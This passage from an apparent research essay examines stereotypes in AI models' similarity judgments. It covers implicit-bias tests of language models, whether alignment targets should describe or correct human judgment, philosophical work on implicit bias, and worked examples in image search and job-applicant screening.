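| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four models showed clear bias without reasoning, and reasoning greatly reduced it in two of them. The reduction was largest for well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt or gender with careers. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations. A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets a model detect a stereotype it has learned to avoid but doesn't remove the association itself.

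*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with descriptions that imply a person's group without naming it. In one example, a small Llama model declined to answer a loaded question about a "Muslim" or a man named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". When the text did not contain enough information to answer, open-weight models showed more than six times as much bias with these descriptions as with explicit labels.

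Bias about caste was the most severe and bias about gender the least, perhaps because developers have paid more attention to gender. Instructing the models to be fair or to reason step by step did little to close the gap. Showing them a few examples of good answers reduced the indirect bias by 79%, but bias about caste was still four times as high as bias about any other attribute. Vedula and colleagues also cite research suggesting that training against explicit bias can make indirect bias worse. If a model learns not to detect race in an ambiguous text, the text won't trigger the safeguards against racial bias that the model learned in training.

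Researchers disagree about whether more capable models do worse on indirect tests. Bai and colleagues found more bias in larger models, while a study of 50 models cited by Vedula and colleagues found no such pattern. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models on Straattaal, a way of speaking common among young people in Dutch cities. Models had to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with or without a migration background. The larger and newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the strongest associations. Naming the ethnic groups openly made the associations stronger, though one might expect the opposite.

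Some of the measured bias may be knowledge of who speaks Straattaal. When the researchers counted only words that a model could paraphrase correctly, the bias scores fell but the pattern remained. Psychologists similarly debate whether the Implicit Association Test measures what people have learned from their surroundings more than what they believe. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model will treat people unfairly, but it does show that the association remains and could influence the model's answers.

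Training a model's outputs is even less useful for the image models that researchers align with similarity judgments. For example, a photo search engine that ranks pictures by cosine similarity doesn't write answers, so it can't be trained to refuse.

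## Whether the target should describe human judgment or correct it

Researchers who know how to remove a stereotype from an alignment target still have to decide whether they should. A descriptive target records how people judge similarity, including their stereotypes, while a corrected target leaves out associations that someone considers wrong or harmful. Muttenthaler and colleagues hope that models can learn from human knowledge without imitating its imperfections, but someone has to decide what counts as an imperfection. People who collect labels for text face the same choice and have clearer terms for it.

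### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking people to label data. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

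To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and gave each group different instructions. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when everyone agrees.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
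| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no visible effect, and annotators who received it seem to have kept using their own judgment, as some did in A View From Somewhere when told to ignore facial expressions. Prescriptive guidelines for similarity would have to specify which properties count and how to treat cases such as lipstick and corsets. Even then, high agreement would only show that annotators had followed the guidelines, which could be wrong.

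The THINGS judgments are descriptive, but AligNet trains models to match a pooled version of them. Röttger and colleagues object to this kind of pooling because it hides informative disagreement and can discard minority views. Developers then use a description of people's judgments as a standard for models, although nobody decided what that standard should be.

A researcher can also correct the target by scaling down the feminine dimension of THINGS, without asking annotators to follow guidelines. One advantage of prescriptive annotation is that its written guidelines show which view was chosen, so other people can examine and challenge it. Scaling down a dimension loses this advantage unless the researcher publishes the changes.

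### Arguments for recording judgments as they are

A scientific model of how people judge similarity has to include their stereotypes, if people use them. Stolier and Freeman found that stereotypes predict which faces people briefly miscategorize, and a model corrected to remove stereotypes would get this wrong. This is a decisive reason to keep a descriptive target for research on the mind, but it doesn't apply to products that aren't meant to explain anyone's behavior. A target that pools many people's judgments is also an imperfect description, because it may not match any individual's judgments.

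A second reason to keep stereotypes is that a system may need them to recognize stereotyping. To flag an advertisement that shows only women cleaning, for example, a model needs to represent the link between women and housework. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, argue that removing bias from language models often deprives them of descriptively or ethically useful information, but that leaving it in can perpetuate or amplify it.

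However, knowing about a stereotype is different from grouping things by it. A language model can represent that many people think of nurses as women without treating every nurse as a woman, but a similarity space (the arrangement of items by how similar a model rates them) can't mark a similarity as merely what many people think. If nurses are closer to women than to men in that space, any system that ranks by similarity will use that closeness, whatever its source. A developer who wants to detect stereotypes could instead train a separate classifier on examples of them.

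Critics of correction can also point out that it gives power to whoever makes the corrections. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe bias and fairness as contested concepts with several, sometimes conflicting, definitions. Röttger and colleagues warn that people who write prescriptive guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in writing them. A company could also use the tools that remove gender stereotypes to remove associations that embarrass it.

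But researchers who leave the judgments uncorrected also have power over the target, because they choose the pictures, recruit the annotators and decide how to combine the answers. Each of these choices affects which stereotypes reach the target, and outsiders may find such choices harder to spot than a published list of corrections. The worry about power is therefore a better reason to make corrections public and open to challenge than to avoid making them.

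### Do systems need human-like similarities to learn human values?

Another argument for a descriptive target is that representing similarity as people do may help a system learn what they value. Suppose a household robot steals candy and its owner objects. The robot should infer that it shouldn't steal other things either, without having to steal them first. This inference is easier if the robot represents different thefts as similar.

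Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. They asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, fairness and loyalty.

A simple learning program then received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of 20 language models. In the first phase, it made 1,000 choices, each from a random set of ten actions drawn from 25 of the 50. Its reward for each choice was the action's average human rating plus a little random noise. In the second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without learning from further feedback.

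Programs did better on the new actions when their similarities were closer to people's. The rank correlation between alignment and average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.60 for loyalty and 0.35 for fairness. Difficulty was the only attribute for which closer alignment did not help, perhaps because what is difficult depends on the person.

These correlations could reflect other differences between the language models. Wynn and colleagues got better evidence by moving each model's similarities step by step toward the human ones, which improved performance for every model. They also tried similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. With these, the program made 438 immoral choices on new actions, compared with 18 with the human similarities.

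The results for safety during learning were mixed. For morality and three other values, programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50 in the first phase. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were just under the cutoff and that the programs chose far fewer severely bad ones. When nine large language models played the same game through text, the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.10, probably because most of them rarely chose immoral actions anyway.

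None of this shows that the benefit depends on stereotypes, which the researchers did not measure. The actions they used would also be poorly suited to testing this, because most concern favors, promises and rewards, although one describes divorcing a wife for not cleaning the house from top to bottom every day.

The way the program generalizes suggests that some stereotypes would do harm. In the simplest case, it has seen one action, and every action has a similarity of 1 to itself. Its prediction for a new action is then

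predicted value = similarity to the known action × value of the known action

with values measured from a neutral point of zero. Suppose people give "hire a careless driver" a value of −30, and the new action is "hire an elderly driver". If the two actions have a similarity of 0.2, the program predicts −6. If a stereotype of elderly people as careless raises the similarity to 0.5, it predicts −15. Disapproval spreads from careless drivers to elderly ones in the same way that it spreads from stealing candy to stealing money.

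Stereotypes might still help the program learn some of the ten values, such as how much an action raises a person's perceived social status, which depends partly on other people's prejudices. To test this, researchers could add actions that differ only in the gender or age of the person involved, remove the effect of that attribute from the human similarity judgments, and repeat the experiment. If the program learned morality and fairness just as well, those two values would not be a reason to keep the stereotypes.

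### Arguments for correcting the target

People often reject their own automatic associations when they think about them. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, describes experiments in which white students talked with either a white or a Black experimenter and then took a concentration test. Those who talked with the Black experimenter did worse on average, especially if they had shown a stronger automatic association between Black people and negative words. Gendler interprets this as the effect of suppressing associations that conflicted with the students' aim of treating people equally.

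"Human judgment" can mean a person's first answer or their considered one, and a descriptive target could record either. If annotators would reject an association on reflection, a target built from their quick choices misrepresents what they think. But researchers shouldn't assume that everyone would reject the same associations, or that people who disown one in public have rejected it in private. They could show annotators the gendered patterns in their answers and let them revise those answers, which would give some evidence of which associations they reject on reflection.

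Scale is another argument for correcting human judgment. A person who associates nurses with women affects the people they meet, but a widely used model can repeat the association in every search or ranking, and may turn a majority's choice into a rule. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, quotes the philosopher Tommie Shelby's point that racial wrongs that seem minor one at a time can together create a heavy burden. Small errors in a ranking can add up in the same way if the same people lose out each time.

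Scale also multiplies mistakes made in correcting the target. If a correction separated "pregnant" from "woman", every system built on the model could have the same error. The argument for correction is strongest for associations that match no fact, such as the one between African American names and unpleasant words, because removing them loses little useful information.

Finally, pooling judgments can make the majority's view look like everyone's. This is a good objection to descriptive targets as researchers usually build them, but a corrected target also replaces many views with one. Developers who care about minority views have more reason to record disagreement than to choose a different single answer.

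### Associations that match real statistics

Correction is hardest to justify when an association is accurate. A base rate is how common something is in a group, and ignoring it leads to errors. Gendler gives the example of a pilot who identifies an attacking plane as Cambodian. The pilot is right 80% of the time, but 85% of the planes in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 planes, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The chance that this plane is Cambodian is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

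Gendler contrasts this with the experience of the Black historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, Franklin hosted a dinner at a Washington club where very few members were Black and nearly all the attendants were. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Her guess that he was an attendant took account of the base rate, but it was wrong and insulting.

According to Gendler, anyone who lives in a society structured by race but rejects its racial categories faces a dilemma. They can either fail to record accurate information about groups, and so reason badly, or record it and then spend mental effort controlling the associations it creates. Gendler concludes that living in such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

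People sometimes refuse to use base rates for moral reasons. In a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues that Gendler discusses, most participants accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighborhoods until they learned that the risk was linked to race. Gendler adds that this refusal might still be fair, since the link between risk and race presumably reflects past injustice.

The story about Franklin supports the dilemma less than it first appears to, because someone who reasoned well from all the evidence would not have handed him the coat check. He was wearing a suit, and the attendants wore uniforms. Suppose that 95 of every 100 Black men in the lobby were attendants and the other five were members. If 1% of attendants and all members wore suits, there would be about one attendant in a suit for every five members, so the chance that a Black man in a suit was an attendant would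 be only about 16%.

Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that even an accurate stereotype often makes judgments of individuals less accurate, because it changes how people notice and remember evidence. In one experiment she cites, participants watched a video of one person shoving another. When a Black person shoved a white person, 75% judged the shove violent, compared with 17% when a white person shoved a Black person. Puddifoot accepts that a base rate can help when nothing else is known about someone, but once there is other evidence, ignoring the stereotype may be both fairer and more accurate.

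In *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, Madva proposes a different solution. He points out that nobody aims to know everything, and that knowledge is worth having only for some purpose. People who forgot all stereotypes could no longer recognize the injustices that stereotypes cause. He argues that the problem is how easily this knowledge comes to mind, so people should learn to recall it only when it is relevant. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* similarly concludes that people can avoid the drawbacks by changing their immediate surroundings.

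### How the dilemma changes for a model

Part of Gendler's dilemma is that people find it mentally tiring to suppress an association. This doesn't apply to a similarity model, because its developers can suppress an association by setting a dimension to zero. They still risk losing information about base rates, but similarities are a poor way to store base rates in the first place.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so "nurse" and "woman" get the same score in either order. Most nurses in the United States are women, but only a small share of women are nurses. No single number can express both facts, and a cosine of 0.45 doesn't specify a percentage for either. A developer who needs the share of women among nurses can look it up in employment statistics, which are more accurate and easier to update. Removing the association from the similarities therefore loses less factual information than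 it might seem to.

Madva's solution is harder to apply. An ordinary cosine uses every number in the representation, whether or not it is relevant to the task. In Madva's terms, all of a model's associations are equally accessible unless an added step, such as Born and colleagues' reweighting by context, reduces the weight of gender when it doesn't matter.

### Can a similarity wrong someone?

Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if the evidence seems to support it. Her main example is Spencer, a waiter who believes that a Black diner will tip less than the white diners. He cites studies that found lower average tips from Black diners, and he says he feels no ill will. She asks readers to assume that he still wrongs the diner, then considers where the wrong could lie.

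If the wrong lay only in Spencer's actions, he would do nothing wrong as long as he gave everyone the same service. To test this, Basu imagines a security guard who believes that a customer named Jada has stolen the purse she is carrying. The guard dislikes his employer, so he lets her pass as he would if he thought she had paid. Basu thinks that Jada is still wronged, because people care what others believe about them as well as how others treat them. She also rejects the view that racist beliefs must be false or hateful to wrong someone, since Spencer's belief seems to be neither.

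In the Journal Entries podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), Gardiner disputes that such a case is possible, arguing that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical mistakes. On this view, morality does not change what the evidence supports. Spencer's studies are about averages, and most people in both groups could tip well even if the averages differ. If so, he would have no good reason to expect a bad tip from this particular diner.

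Basu and Gardiner disagree about why Spencer is wrong, but both give reasons not to judge an individual by a group average. In an essay in The Philosopher, Basu also warns that unjust social structures have distorted the evidence people encounter, an idea she credits to Jessie Munton. An association can therefore accurately describe a society and still result from its injustices.

It is less clear that any of this applies to a similarity space, which contains no beliefs. The closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is not a claim about any person and is neither true nor false. It is more like the mental habits that lead to beliefs. Basu considers whether the wrong lies in these habits, and asks how a biased framework could wrong anyone by itself, before it contains any beliefs. Her argument gives little reason to think that a general association between concepts can wrong anyone, although Abbasi and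 colleagues count a stereotyped representation as a harm in itself.

The argument is more relevant when a model encodes particular people. If a store's camera system placed Jada's photograph close to pictures of shoplifters because of her race, the result would resemble the guard's belief, especially if the system turned that placement into a risk score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a similar point about COMPAS, an algorithm that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. It suggests that a prediction about a woman named Brisha Borden may wrong her even if no judge acts on it. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* defends the related theory that people can morally criticize a model for performing differently for disadvantaged groups, regardless of its predictions' effects.

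These arguments depend on a model's output being something like a belief, which many people will doubt. Developers don't have to resolve that question to see that a stereotype matters more in practice when a system uses it to assess an individual than when it only affects how close two concepts are in the model's representation.

### Three compromises

One compromise is to keep a representation that describes human judgment but limit how systems use it, much as Madva recommends for people. This preserves information for research and for detecting stereotypes. It works best while one organization controls both the model and its uses, because other people can use a released model without the limits.

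Developers could also choose the target to suit the model's purpose, as Röttger and colleagues recommend for labels. But developers often reuse general image models for tasks nobody planned. An AligNet student model could end up in a psychology experiment, a photo search engine or a hiring tool, so its developers would need to document which target they used and what it is unsuitable for.

Developers could also keep several targets, for example one for each group of annotators with similar views, and let users choose. This avoids treating the majority's view as everyone's, but good data would be expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of people's views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study they mention collected ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts, while THINGS has about 1.7 million pairs of objects. Statistical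 models that share information between similar annotators would reduce the cost, but someone would still have to choose the default target, which most users would probably never change.

### A model for psychology

For a psychologist who wants to predict how people group objects or faces, the target should describe human judgment as it is. It should also keep annotators or groups of annotators separate where possible, because averaging can hide differences the psychologist wants to explain.

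The psychologist can still use a corrected target as a comparison. If a model without the gender dimensions predicts people's choices less well than the full model, gender probably influenced those choices. If it predicts them equally well, the gender dimensions may have had little effect, or other dimensions may carry the same information.

### Image search

Suppose a photo collection contains 100 pictures of nurses, 80 of women and 20 of men. If a stereotype gives each picture of a man a slightly lower similarity to the word "nurse", a search engine that ranks by similarity will put all 80 pictures of women first, and the first 20 results will include no men. A person who wants search results to reflect the real world therefore has as much reason to object as one who wants to remove stereotypes.

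Deleting all gender information would solve this problem, but it would make the search engine worse at finding men's winter coats, or stereotyped 1950s advertisements for a historian. Limiting how the system uses gender seems better, because the developers control the ranking. They could keep gender for searches that mention it and, for searches such as "nurse", mix the results so the top ones include a chosen share of men.

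The developers would still have to choose that share. It could match the photo collection (20% in this example) or the workforce, or they could show equal numbers of men and women. A search for typical nurses and a search for careers brochure pictures might call for different shares. The developers could let users choose, but they should explain the default, since most people would see only that.

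### Screening job applicants

The case for correcting the target is strongest in hiring, because the system assesses individuals and has evidence about each one. Puddifoot imagines a panel choosing a neuroscience researcher. One candidate has taken maternity leave and has spent a semester at a prestigious foreign institution. If the panel knows her gender, they are more likely to remember the leave, which fits a stereotype, and to doubt her commitment to her career. Puddifoot argues that they would often judge her more accurately if they had less information but a more balanced picture of her.

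A program that ranks applicants by similarity could make a comparable mistake. Suppose it represents each applicant with two numbers, the first for skill and the second for gender, where negative values represent men. It compares each applicant with a profile based on past employees, most of whom were men.

| | Representation | Cosine with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of past employees | (0.9, −0.3) | 1.00 |
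| Male applicant | (0.8, −0.3) | 1.00 |
| Female applicant | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.78 |

The applicants are equally skilled, but the man ranks higher. A mostly male past workforce doesn't justify this ranking, because the program already has direct evidence of skill. Setting the second number to zero gives both applicants a cosine of 1.

Real representations are harder to correct because debiasing often leaves some gender information behind. Employers might therefore do better to use a model trained on job-specific criteria instead of general similarity judgments.

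Whichever model the employer uses, they would have to compare its rankings of equally qualified men and women. This requires records of applicants' gender, which the employer can keep separate from the ranking program. A descriptive model could also help by showing which details in an application people associate with women or men. The employer could then check whether those details change the ranking.
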